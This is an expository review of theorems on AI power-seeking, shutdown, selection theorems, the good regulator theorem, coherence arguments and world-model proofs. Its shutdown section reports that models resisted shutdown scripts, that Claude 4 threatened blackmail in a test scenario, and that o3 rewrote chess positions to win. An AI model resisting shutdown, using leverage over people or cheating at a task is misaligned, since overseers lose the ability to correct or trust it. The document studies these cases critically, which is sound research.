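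The count also depends on how the model divides the world into states. If Pac-Man's "game over" screen came in a billion versions, most reward functions would favour dying. And if a chatbot's state includes everything it has written, each message leads to a new state with equally many possible continuations, so with independent random rewards every state has the same POWER. Turner has answered that the division is not a matter of opinion, because the designers determine the states when they choose what the system can sense and do. This resolves the problem of the billion screens, since Pac-Man has only one, but not the problem of Dreamland, whose states really are different.

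Thorstad's other main objection is that permutations don't tell us much about any particular agent. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't mean this person could easily have become one, because their upbringing did not assign the numbers at random. Turner and colleagues had conceded part of this objection, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The theorem could still describe training mistakes if these were spread evenly over the possible goals, but nobody has shown that they are.

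Turner went further than the critics in a May 2023 note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims and "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gave a badly unrealistic picture of reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by reward. Rewards change the system's internal parameters during training, and so its later behaviour, but the trained system does not necessarily try to obtain reward. Turner thinks better of the work on retargetability, which he believes has a chance of applying to realistic agents and training processes.

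### What random goals favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what a rational agent would then be likely to do. Gallow finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping the agent's present desires, and towards choices that lead to more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

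The bias against chance comes from averaging. Suppose the agent can have one outcome for certain or choose between two coin flips, each between two further outcomes, and that its desire for each outcome is an independent draw from the same bell curve. The value of a coin flip is the average of two draws, so it is usually closer to the middle and less likely to be the highest of the three. The agent will take the certain outcome about 37% of the time and each coin flip about 32% of the time. With only two options, each is equally likely to be better, however uncertain their outcomes are. Gallow also proves that each option in a one-off choice between n has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, so even the least likely of three options has at least a 25% chance.

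The bias towards later choices agrees with Turner's theorem. It can coincide with a bias towards survival, but the two are different. Gallow suggests that a new and disruptive agent may leave more to chance by surviving than by shutting down, in which case the biases conflict. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the bias towards keeping one's desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

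Gallow's most useful distinction is between what would be valuable to have and what it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. POWER measures only how well an agent could do once it had reached a state. The theorem about actions covers what agents would pursue, but only when the alternatives are separate regions with matching options, and it does not allow for a penalty on one of them.

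### Why power cannot rank every pair of options

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney takes a middle position. Tarsney represents a situation by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that an agent could bring about from there. More power means a larger set. In the clearest case, the smaller set lies entirely inside the larger one without touching its edge. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others then prefers the larger set, because for any lottery in the smaller set, the larger one contains a slightly better lottery, with a little probability moved from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more.

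This argument does not use permutations, so Thorstad's objection about particular agents does not apply to it. It also implies that the agent would accept some risk to get the larger set. The condition is necessary as well, because if the smaller set touches the edge of the larger one, some possible agent's favourite lottery is at that point, and that agent gains nothing. But Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely meet the condition, since most open some possibilities and close others.

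It would be more useful to have a measure of power that ranks every pair of situations, so that an agent with unknown goals would always be at least as likely to choose the more powerful one. Tarsney proves that no such ranking exists if all we assume is that the agent's preferences don't favour any outcome in advance, that no preferences are impossible, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything. His proof compares two situations. With four possible outcomes, they look like this:

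- Situation 1: the agent can rule out one outcome, and each of the other three then has a probability of 1/3.
- Situation 2: the agent can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, and each of the other three then has a probability of 1/6.

An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, so it can expect 1 in situation 1 and 5/6 in situation 2. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, so it can expect 1/3 in situation 1 and 1/2 in situation 2. Situation 1 is therefore the more likely choice if nearly all agents are easy to please, and situation 2 is if nearly all are hard to please. Both assumptions treat the four outcomes alike but rank the situations in opposite orders, so no single ranking can be right under both. POWER ranks every pair of states, but only after somebody has chosen a distribution of rewards.

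Tarsney argues that the theorems are more informative about agents close to absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent wants, it could not do better than to have absolute power, and since expected utility varies smoothly, being close to absolute power is almost as good. So if an AI system had a real chance of gaining such power, most goals would give it a reason to try, unless its prospects were already very good or it would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. In a world where many agents keep one another in check, as people do now, we could predict much less from the theorems.

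Tarsney also points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If the members of a group ordering a pizza are so deferential that they will accept any suggestion, each member has absolute power over the toppings. Showing that seeking power leads to disempowering people therefore requires the further assumption that the agents want different things and won't give way.

The biases Gallow identifies are weak and Tarsney's ranking has gaps, but these limitations may matter less for judging risk than for predicting behaviour. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. However, that figure depends on treating the agent's goals as random, so it relies on the assumption about training that Thorstad disputes.

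### Experiments on shutdown

Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether language models avoid shutdown. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes the most thorough of these experiments, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

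When the researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when they explained that this applied even if it interrupted the task, and fell to 2% when they added that the instruction took priority over all others.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a follow-up with three leading models. The models stopped resisting shutdown when told that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. They also stopped when told that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them, although a system that valued its own survival should have resisted more on hearing this. The results fit better with the explanation that the models were trying to finish the task and were unsure which instruction mattered most.

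Two other results are more dramatic but harder to interpret. In a test by Anthropic, Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In another experiment, models played chess against a much stronger program, and o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games.

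Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticize this kind of research on behalf of the UK AI Security Institute. They compare it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which researchers relied on anecdotes and did not say in advance what would count as language. They note that the blackmail scenario put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways to reach its goal. As a control for the shutdown experiments, they suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert, mentioning that another is better, and checking whether it wavers in the same way. If it does, the shutdown results may reflect conflicting instructions in general. They accept the chess result for o3, though the chess study also counted some merely unexpected moves as cheating.

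None of the theorems predicted these results. The theorems are about agents whose goals are unknown, whereas these models had been told what to do, and a model obviously cannot finish a list of problems once it is shut down. Counting permutations also cannot explain why a few added words reduced resistance from about 90% to nearly zero. None of these experiments tested the theorem on retargetability, which would require training the same model many times, changing which outcomes earn a reward, and counting how often it avoided shutdown.

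A theorem that Elliott Thornley published in 2024 comes closest. It concerns an agent that can prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways and that it cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed, it will reliably prevent the pressing. Thorstad thinks this may describe the models before anyone told them to accept shutdown. Once someone has asked them to, an agent that cares about people's wishes is no longer indifferent to tampering, and the request may also convince it that continuing to run is dangerous. This explains the effect of the instructions only after the fact, and it gives no percentages.

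### The theorems and the four questions

Turner and colleagues showed that a tendency to keep options open can arise from the structure of an environment, without any human-like instincts. This settled part of an older debate, in which LeCun and others had suggested that the fear of power-seeking machines came only from seeing them as human. The theorems don't settle the part of Bostrom's thesis about what a broad range of intelligent agents would actually pursue, because they don't model how agents come to have their goals.

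Turner's theorems give only sufficient conditions, which Turner and colleagues admit are hard to satisfy outside regular environments. Tarsney's results are sharper. His impossibility proof covers every conceivable ranking of situations by power, which makes it a limit in the same sense as Turing's and Shannon's. It is much easier to prove than theirs, though, and it limits what we can predict rather than what agents can do.

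A program can calculate POWER in a small environment once someone has chosen γ and a distribution of rewards, and it can search for a copy by trying every swap of states. Neither is possible for a language model connected to the internet, because nobody can write down the states.

Outside AI research, the theorems have mostly interested philosophers, who have produced better versions and good objections. The clearest practical use comes from Thornley's work. In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives, so that they would have no reason to resist shutdown. The agents collected coins on a small grid, where pressing a button gave them more time. They scored nearly as high as possible on how efficiently they collected coins in the time they had, and on the entropy of how long they lasted, which is highest when every possible length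 is equally likely. Thorstad objects that the agents give up coins they could have had. If a game lasts two steps and the button adds three more, a trained agent presses it only about half the time, even if the extra steps would bring in a thousand coins.

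## Selection theorems and the good regulator

The power-seeking theorems predict an agent's behavior from the structure of its environment, and similar reasoning might predict its internal structure. If a system needs beliefs or goals to do well in a demanding environment, evolution, markets and training will tend to produce systems that have them. Researchers could then start from good performance, which is easier to define than agency, and prove what structure it requires.

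John Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, proposed this as a research programme. A selection theorem says something about which kinds of agent a selection process will favour across a broad class of environments. Wentworth describes a kind of agent by its "type signature", a term from programming, where a function's type specifies what sort of data goes in and comes out. An agent's type signature has three parts:

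- Representation: what the agent's main components are, and what sort of mathematical object each one is. A goal could be a utility function, for example, or several utility functions at once.
- Interfaces: what goes into and out of each component. A utility function could score the outcomes of bets, states of the whole world, or things in the agent's own picture of the world, such as whether its friends are happy.
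- Embedding: how the components relate to the neurons, transistors or people that make up the agent.

Most selection theorems show that any strategy without a certain structure does worse than some other strategy, but they do not describe how evolution or training would find the better one. The result about Kelly's betting rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, is an exception. Among people who make the same series of independent bets, those who follow the rule will almost certainly end up with most of the money, whether or not there is any philosophical reason to bet that way.

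Wentworth gathered older results of this sort and expected better ones to merge eventually into a few "Fundamental Theorems of Agency".

### What Conant and Ashby proved

One of the older results is about control. Roger Conant and the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby stated it in the title of their 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Engineers had treated modelling as one way among others to design a controller, and many people had suggested that the brain works by modelling its surroundings. Conant and Ashby claimed that they had proved modelling necessary and so given brain science a theoretical basis.

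In their setup, a system is in some state S, such as the weather outside. A regulator takes an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z, such as the temperature indoors. The best regulators are those that make the entropy of Z as small as possible, so that the outcome is as predictable as it can be. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another.
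2. Compare how likely the two outcomes are overall, and make the regulator always choose the action that leads to the likelier one. This makes the probabilities more unequal, which lowers the entropy. So the original regulator was not optimal.
3. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single outcome in each state. If several actions produce it, choosing among them at random is an unnecessary complication, so the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same one.

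The regulator's action is thus a function of the system's state, which Conant and Ashby call a model. But this function can be constant. If closing the shutters keeps a room at exactly 20 degrees whatever the weather, a regulator that always closes them is optimal and could hardly be simpler, yet its actions carry no information about the weather. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) points out that constant regulators satisfy the theorem, and concludes that it is a neat result about entropy that has little bearing on models.

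The proof also assumes that the regulator has direct access to the system's state. A regulator that copies the state counts as a model, though it does not have to infer anything. As with Touchette and Lloyd's bound on control, low entropy need not mean a good result. A thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit achieves the minimum entropy.

### Remembering before the goal is clear

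In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth changed the problem so that the regulator benefits from building a model. The regulator receives data X about the system and stores a memory M. Later it receives information Y, which determines its goal, and acts on M and Y alone. It must maximize expected utility while storing as little information as possible.

Suppose a gambler looks at the sky in the morning and writes a note. In the evening, when the gambler has forgotten the sky and has only the note, a bookmaker offers a ticket that pays 1 if it rains the next day, at a price anywhere between 0 and 1. Buying is the right choice if the probability of rain, given that morning's sky, is higher than the price. If one sky makes rain 30% likely and another makes it 40% likely, the right choices differ at a price of 0.35, so the note must distinguish the two skies. Two skies that both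 make rain 30% likely call for the same choice at every price, so the note need not distinguish them. The shortest adequate note therefore records only the probability of rain. If the bookmaker only ever charged 0.5, "likely" or "unlikely" would be enough.

Wentworth's theorem generalizes this. Suppose that whenever two pieces of data imply different probabilities for the system's state, at least one possible Y makes different actions optimal for them. Then the smallest memory that allows optimal decisions is equivalent to the probability distribution over the system's states, given the data. Such a distribution is much closer to what people usually mean by a model, and a constant regulator no longer counts as having one.

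The theorem applies only to perfect regulators, and it needs the limit on memory to rule out other ways of storing the information. Any optimal regulator has to store enough to recover the probabilities, but without the limit, a gambler could photograph the sky and wait until evening to work out the probability of rain. The memory also contains only a belief about the system's present state. The gambler's knowledge of how skies relate to rain is in the rule for writing notes, which the theorem does not describe. Since 2024, researchers have proved results about agents that perform imperfectly, which the next section covers.

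Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repaired the theorem in the opposite way, by covering every good regulator but using a weaker definition of a model. They call an agent a good regulator if the agent and its environment never leave some set of acceptable joint states once they are in it. An observer can then interpret each state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set.

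Suppose a thermostat switches the heating on at 20 degrees and off at 22, and the room warms or cools by one degree a minute. Eventually, the room is always at 20 or 21 degrees when the heating is on and at 21 or 22 when it is off. So we can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 20 or 21 degrees and "off" as the belief that it is at 21 or 22, and these beliefs stay true as the thermostat switches.

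The same method assigns a doorstop a single unchanging belief, that the door is open. The theorem covers so many regulators because its requirements are this weak. Virgo and colleagues accept that some models are trivial, and use this to explain how simple robots can perform tasks without any apparent model. They also accept that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent.

### Utility and the money pump

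The best-known selection theorems concern preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that compares lotteries over outcomes. They showed that the agent acts as if maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
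- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% is the same in both cases, and likewise for any other percentage above zero.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

To see where the utilities come from, suppose someone prefers a concert to a film and a film to staying at home. Give the concert a utility of 1 and staying at home 0. By continuity and the other axioms, some chance of the concert, with staying at home as the alternative, is exactly as good as the film. If that chance is 60%, the film has a utility of 0.6. Now suppose a lottery gives the concert half of the time and the film the other half. By independence, we can replace the film with its equivalent gamble, so the lottery is as good as a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% chance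 of the concert, and its expected utility is also 0.8. Any lottery can be reduced to a chance of the best outcome in the same way.

The theorem does not explain why an agent should satisfy the axioms. The usual argument, known as the money pump, is that an agent that violates them can lose money for nothing. Suppose somebody prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, mushroom to onion, and onion to pineapple, strongly enough to pay a cent for each improvement. Starting with onion, they pay a trader a cent for mushroom, another for pineapple and a third for onion. They now have the pizza they started with and are three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

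Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* treats the argument against circular preferences as one of "a large family of coherence theorems". Logic does not determine which pizza topping is best, but an agent with any consistent ranking of toppings will not pay to go in circles. Many writers on AI risk have inferred that a sufficiently advanced AI system will avoid such losses and therefore behave as an expected utility maximizer.

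### Whether exploitable agents become utility maximizers

This inference needs a theorem showing that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another available to it. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley reviewed the results people had cited and found that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve losses. Dutch book arguments, which construct sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's probabilities but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does show that only expected utility maximizers avoid inferior policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

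Thornley mainly disputes the completeness axiom. Suppose you cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to either one would make you prefer that one. If it doesn't, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent your preferences.

There is a money pump for gaps as well. Suppose you are offered the egg or the album and take the album, then trade it for a scratched egg. Neither choice goes against your preferences, but you end up with a scratched egg when you could have had a perfect one. You were free to refuse the trade, though. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. If you know which trades are coming and plan ahead, this policy protects you from every such pump and never requires you to act against your preferences.

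Some critics replied that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow, since the cited theorems clearly concern coherence in some sense. They may be right about the term, but the inference about AI still depends on the stronger theorem. Others replied that an agent without a preference between two things will accept a swap in either direction, and so can be money-pumped. But an agent that wants to avoid losses can remember what it gave up and refuse swaps that would complete the pump. Its choices then depend on its history, which is unusual but not obviously a defect.

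Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) also examines the argument that an agent that avoids exploitation will maximize expected utility. It concludes that the argument fails, though in a way that helps us see how to model advanced AI. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) defends the weaker claim that an agent that notices it is wasting resources has a reason to change, even if it never becomes fully consistent. This seems more defensible, but the force may be weak, and the theorems do not measure its strength.

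The strength of a coherence argument depends partly on the environment. The pizza trader loses only if somebody offers the right trades in the right order, and only if the trader cares about money and not the fun of trading. Commenting on Wentworth's programme, Rohin Shah similarly argued that coherence arguments need an extra assumption, such as a resource that the agent values only for what it can buy. Without one, we can always say that an agent that trades in circles wanted to do so.

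### Committees with a veto

Wentworth had earlier argued that incomplete preferences are harmless. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he represented them as a committee that makes a change only if no member objects. If one member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, the committee will swap a plain pizza for either, but will never swap one topping for the other. He argued that, if there are finitely many options, a committee of utility maximizers can represent any preferences without cycles. His main example was a financial market, which can lack a utility function even if every trader has one, because its behaviour depends on which traders have become rich. He left open the case of uncertain outcomes.

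He reversed himself in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with a colleague. The committee members in this essay rank three pizzas as follows.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John's utility | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David's utility | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose that half of the time John and David have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David the second, so they end up with mushroom half of the time and anchovy the other half. If they agree in advance not to use these vetoes, they get anchovy half of the time and pepperoni the other half, which raises John's expected utility from 1.5 to 2 and David's from 2 to 2.5. If the offers are not equally common, they can randomize whether to use a veto. For example, if pepperoni is offered twice as often as anchovy, John always gives up his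 veto and David gives up his half of the time, so that anchovy remains as common as before and pepperoni replaces mushroom.

So committees have a reason to make contracts that complete their preferences, and the essay argues that they stop making them only when the committee acts like a single utility maximizer. The argument assumes that members share beliefs about future offers, and the essay does not claim to be rigorous.

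Thornley replied that the committee loses out because its members look only one step ahead. An agent with incomplete preferences that foresees the offer of pepperoni will accept anchovy on the way to it, so it does not need to complete its preferences. An agent that cannot foresee the offer will not notice the loss, so it has no reason to change. This reply works for agents that modify themselves, but less well if a designer or a training process shapes a short-sighted agent from outside, because selection might then complete the agent's preferences without the agent understanding why. Thornley concedes that this could happen. It matters for his proposal to make AI systems accept shutdown, which relies on gaps in their preferences. Whether training closes such gaps is an empirical question.

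### The programme two years on

Reviews on the forum where Wentworth published the programme were favourable but reported few results. In early 2023, a reviewer with the username DragonGod called it the most promising approach of its kind and compared it to the theory of algorithms. Any method that sorts n items by comparing pairs needs at least about n log n comparisons, whatever computer runs it, and selection theorems might give similar guarantees about AI systems. But DragonGod doubted that "agent" was the right category, because language models trained only to predict text do not fit it well.

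Another reviewer, Vika, thought the programme one of the most useful directions in the field because it applies directly to machine learning. Thomas Kwa, writing about two years after Wentworth's post, valued the lesson that any argument from coherence should be an argument about selection. But he had seen little follow-up research and wondered whether the problem was too hard for the field at that stage. Work on regulators has continued since then. For example, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the original result to outcomes that depend partly on chance.

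### How fruitful the results have been

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does better on the four questions than anything else in this section. Daniel Bernoulli had proposed ranking gambles by expected utility in 1738, but it was unclear why anyone should use that formula. The theorem identifies exactly which preferences over lotteries can be represented as maximising expected utility, and economists have used it for decades. However, it starts from preferences, so it does not help us decide which things have them. It also does not show that evolution or training would produce preferences that satisfy the axioms. Wentworth's programme was meant to show this, but nobody has done so for expected utility.

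Whether a brain needs a model of its surroundings was also an older question, and Conant and Ashby's proof does not settle it. Wentworth's version answers it exactly for perfect regulators with minimal memory and sufficiently varied goals, but probably no brain meets those conditions.

The theorems about preferences come with a partial test of whether an agent satisfies their axioms. We can offer a person or a program a series of choices and look for cycles, or estimate utilities as in the concert example. A few choices can reveal a violation, but no finite number can show that an agent satisfies all four axioms. In a small simulation, we can calculate the probabilities that Wentworth's theorem requires and check whether a regulator's memory encodes them.

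Conant and Ashby's paper had more than 1,700 citations by 2024. Virgo and colleagues trace its influence in control theory and in some work on the free energy principle, a theory of how brains and organisms work. Judged by citations, the paper is a great success outside its own field, but it was mostly the claim in its title that spread. The theorem is equally true of the regulator that always closes the shutters.

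## Proofs that capable agents contain a world model

The repaired version of the good regulator theorem applies only to perfect regulators, and real agents make mistakes. Since 2024, researchers have proved that an agent that performs well in enough situations, or on enough goals, must contain a world model, meaning enough information to predict the effects of its actions. These results bear on a long dispute in artificial intelligence over whether agents need such models. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot that keeps sensing and reacting does not need an internal one. Developers have since built systems that handle a wide range of tasks without an explicit model, although there are signs that some of them form one anyway.

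### Doing well when the environment changes

In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that an agent whose regret stays low under a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximately correct causal model. The lower the agent's regret, the closer its model is to the true one.

Suppose, for example, that an agent bets on whether a lawn will be wet, and the sprinkler wets the lawn 80% of the time when someone turns it on. We tell the agent that we will dry the lawn with probability q and otherwise turn on the sprinkler. The lawn will then be wet with probability 0.8 × (1 − q), so a good agent bets on "wet" when q is below 0.375 and on "dry" when q is above it. We can therefore calculate the 0.8, which is the effect of an intervention, from the point where the agent changes its bet. We can recover more of the causal model by asking about other interventions.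 An agent with some regret may change its bet in slightly the wrong place, so we get only an approximate model.

This theorem makes the strong assumption that the agent can cope with every one of these changes. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) kept the environment fixed and varied the goals instead.

The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has finitely many states, its transition probabilities never change, and an agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is to reach certain states, and perhaps take a certain action there, now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal could be either to repair a machine by a fixed series of steps or to find an engineer and report the fault.

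An agent here is anything that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to some length, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 achieves it at least 60% of the time.

### Reading a probability from a series of bets

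Suppose a robot's pull opens a sticky drawer 30% of the time, and we want to find this number from the robot's choices alone.

1. Choose a state, an action and a possible result. Here these are a closed drawer, a pull and an open drawer.
2. Give the robot a goal with two alternatives. It can step left, and must then pull the closed drawer ten times and have it open at most k times. Or it can step right, and must then pull the closed drawer ten times and have it open more than k times.
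3. Record only the first step, which commits the robot to one of the alternatives.
4. Start with k = 0 and raise it by one each time, until the robot switches from right to left.
5. Convert the switching point into a probability, and repeat the process for every other combination of state, action and result.

Once the robot has stepped left or right, its skill hardly matters. It only has to keep returning to the closed drawer and pulling, and whether each pull opens the drawer is a matter of chance. The number of openings follows the binomial distribution, which gives these chances.

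| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The best bet switches at the median number of openings, which is 3. The median of a binomial distribution is always within 1 of its mean, np, so dividing the median by the number of tries, n, gives a good estimate of the probability p.

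Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gives a formula that also works for agents that bet partly at random. Let q_k be the probability that the agent bets on "at most k". The estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) × [(1 − q₀) + (1 − q₁) + … + (1 − qₙ) − 1/2].

With 10 pulls, an optimal robot bets on "more than k" for k = 0, 1 and 2 but not for any larger k, so the terms add up to 3 and the estimate is (3 − 0.5)/10 = 0.25. With 100 pulls, the bet switches at k = 30 and the estimate is 29.5/100 = 0.295, which reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

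Subtracting the half makes the estimate worse in this example. A robot that switches at 3 out of 10 could be facing any probability between about 0.26 and 0.355. The subtraction gives an estimate of 0.25, which is outside that range, while the estimate without it would be 0.3. The subtraction hardly matters when n is large, because it changes the estimate by only 1/(2n).

In the formal language that Richens and colleagues use, the goal in step 2 has to list every order in which the drawer could open or stay shut, which makes 1,024 sequences for ten pulls. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that goals with only two sequences are enough. We can ask the robot to choose between opening the drawer on one pull and failing on s pulls in a row. The chance of one opening is 0.3, and the chances of one, two, three and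 four failures in a row are 0.7, 0.49, 0.343 and 0.24. As s increases, an optimal robot will first prefer the single opening at s = 4, so the probability must be between about 0.276 and 0.318. Longer runs of openings narrow the range further. Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the general bound that Richens and colleagues give.

### What an imperfect agent reveals

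An agent with a failure rate above zero can sometimes take the worse bet, but only when the two bets are close enough. Suppose δ = 0.5, so the robot may take the worse bet if it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. With ten pulls, it can take the worse bet at k = 2 and k = 3, so it may switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35. With 100 pulls, it can do so only for k from 28 to 31, so the estimate must be between 0.275 and 0.315. We can therefore recover the probability to within 0.025 even if the robot is only half as likely to succeed as the best possible robot at every one of these goals.

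Richens and colleagues prove that with n tries the error is at most

√( p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ)) ).

Here p is the true probability. The formula is quite loose, allowing an error of 0.065 for the robot with 100 pulls and δ = 0.5. Quadrupling the number of tries halves the bound. An agent with δ = 0.99, which may achieve only 1% of the best possible success rate, needs 100 times as many tries as an optimal agent to give the same bound. When δ is small and n is large, a sharper version holds, in which one part of the error shrinks like δ/√n and the other like 1/n.

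An agent doesn't need to know about events too rare to affect its choices. Suppose that pulling the drawer occasionally breaks the handle, and we ask about 100 pulls. If the chance of breakage is below about 0.7% per pull, the handle will more likely than not survive all 100, so an optimal robot makes the same bets whether the chance is 0.6% or zero. The rarer a disaster is, the longer the goals we have to test an agent on to be sure that it knows about it.

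The trade-off between n and δ suggests that even a poor agent must have an accurate model if it pursues long enough goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether such agents exist. They prove that, for any δ below 1, a suboptimal agent that chooses actions based only on its current state will do worse than δ allows on some goal. For example, if an agent does something 10% less reliably than an optimal agent, and a goal requires doing it fifty times, it will succeed only 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent, as often. So no fixed δ below 1 holds for such an agent as goals get longer without limit.

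This undermines the theorem as Richens and colleagues state it, for agents with a failure rate of δ on all goals of a given length. But their proof uses only the betting goals, in which mistakes do not multiply. As long as the robot keeps pulling the drawer after its first step, it will satisfy its side of the bet with the same probability as an optimal robot, whatever else it does.

### Random agents and patchy knowledge

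Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never chooses at random. Cifuentes drops this assumption but then needs δ to be below one half, because an agent that settles every bet by flipping a coin wins half of the time, which is at least half of the best possible rate. Its failure rate on these goals is therefore at most 0.5, even though it knows nothing. Below one half, the agent has to favour the better side of any sufficiently lopsided bet, so we can look for the k at which its preference switches. For the same n and δ, the bound is somewhat weaker than for agents that do not choose at random. With p = 0.3, 100 tries and δ = 0.25, it is 0.085 instead of 0.053.

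Nayebi drops a different assumption. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, a single goal at which the agent always fails makes δ equal to 1, and the bound becomes useless. Nayebi asks only that the agent's regret is low on average over all the bets. The proof starts from an exact formula for the cost of a mistake. If the better side of a bet wins with probability 1/2 + m, and the agent takes the worse side with probability w, its regret is

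w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

Suppose the robot takes the wrong side one time in ten. At k = 1, where the chances are 0.15 and 0.85, it loses about 8% of its best possible chance of success. At k = 2, where they are 0.38 and 0.62, it loses less than 4%. Low regret therefore rules out frequent mistakes on lopsided bets, but we can infer little from it about bets that are nearly even. The share of bets that are nearly even shrinks as n grows.

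Nayebi's error bound has one part that shrinks as n grows and another that is proportional to the average regret and does not shrink. Some term of the second kind is unavoidable, because an agent could know nothing about one transition in fifty and still have low average regret, however long the goals are. The term can also come from the way Nayebi's formula adds up the bets. If the robot takes the better side of every bet 90% of the time, the formula gives 0.336 instead of the true 0.3 with 100 pulls, and approaches 0.34 with more. Cifuentes's method, which looks only for the point where the robot's preference switches, gives 0.29 for the same robot with 100 pulls and gets closer to 0.3 with more.

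Lu and colleagues assume that an agent's knowledge is normally patchy. An agent that uses websites needs to be reliable at a few critical steps, such as logging in or submitting a checkout form, but it can be wrong about pages it never visits. So they test one transition at a time. The agent chooses between "exactly r successes" and "exactly r + 1 successes", and the better choice switches when r + 1 passes p(n + 1). These switching points are evenly spaced, so it is easy to centre the estimate between two of them. For the drawer, the estimate is 3.5/11, or 0.318, with ten pulls, and 30.5/101, or 0.302, with 100.

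If the agent's failure rate on these goals is δ, the error is at most

(1/(1 − 2δ)) × [1/(2(n + 1)) + δ p(1 − p)].

For 100 pulls and δ = 0.1 this comes to 0.032, most of which is due to the part that depends on δ but not on n. The procedure for certifying that an agent knows a transition needs the transition's true probability as an input, to check whether the agent's bets are consistent with it. It can therefore only be used to audit an agent in an environment the auditor already understands.

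### Agents that see only part of the world

Most agents cannot see the full state of their environment. Cifuentes proves that the theorem about random agents still holds for them, and points out that this is very odd. It holds even for a completely blind agent, to which every state looks the same. Such an agent can move at random, and with unlimited time it will eventually pull the drawer a hundred times without noticing. It only has to place the right bet at the start, which requires knowing the probability and doing the arithmetic.

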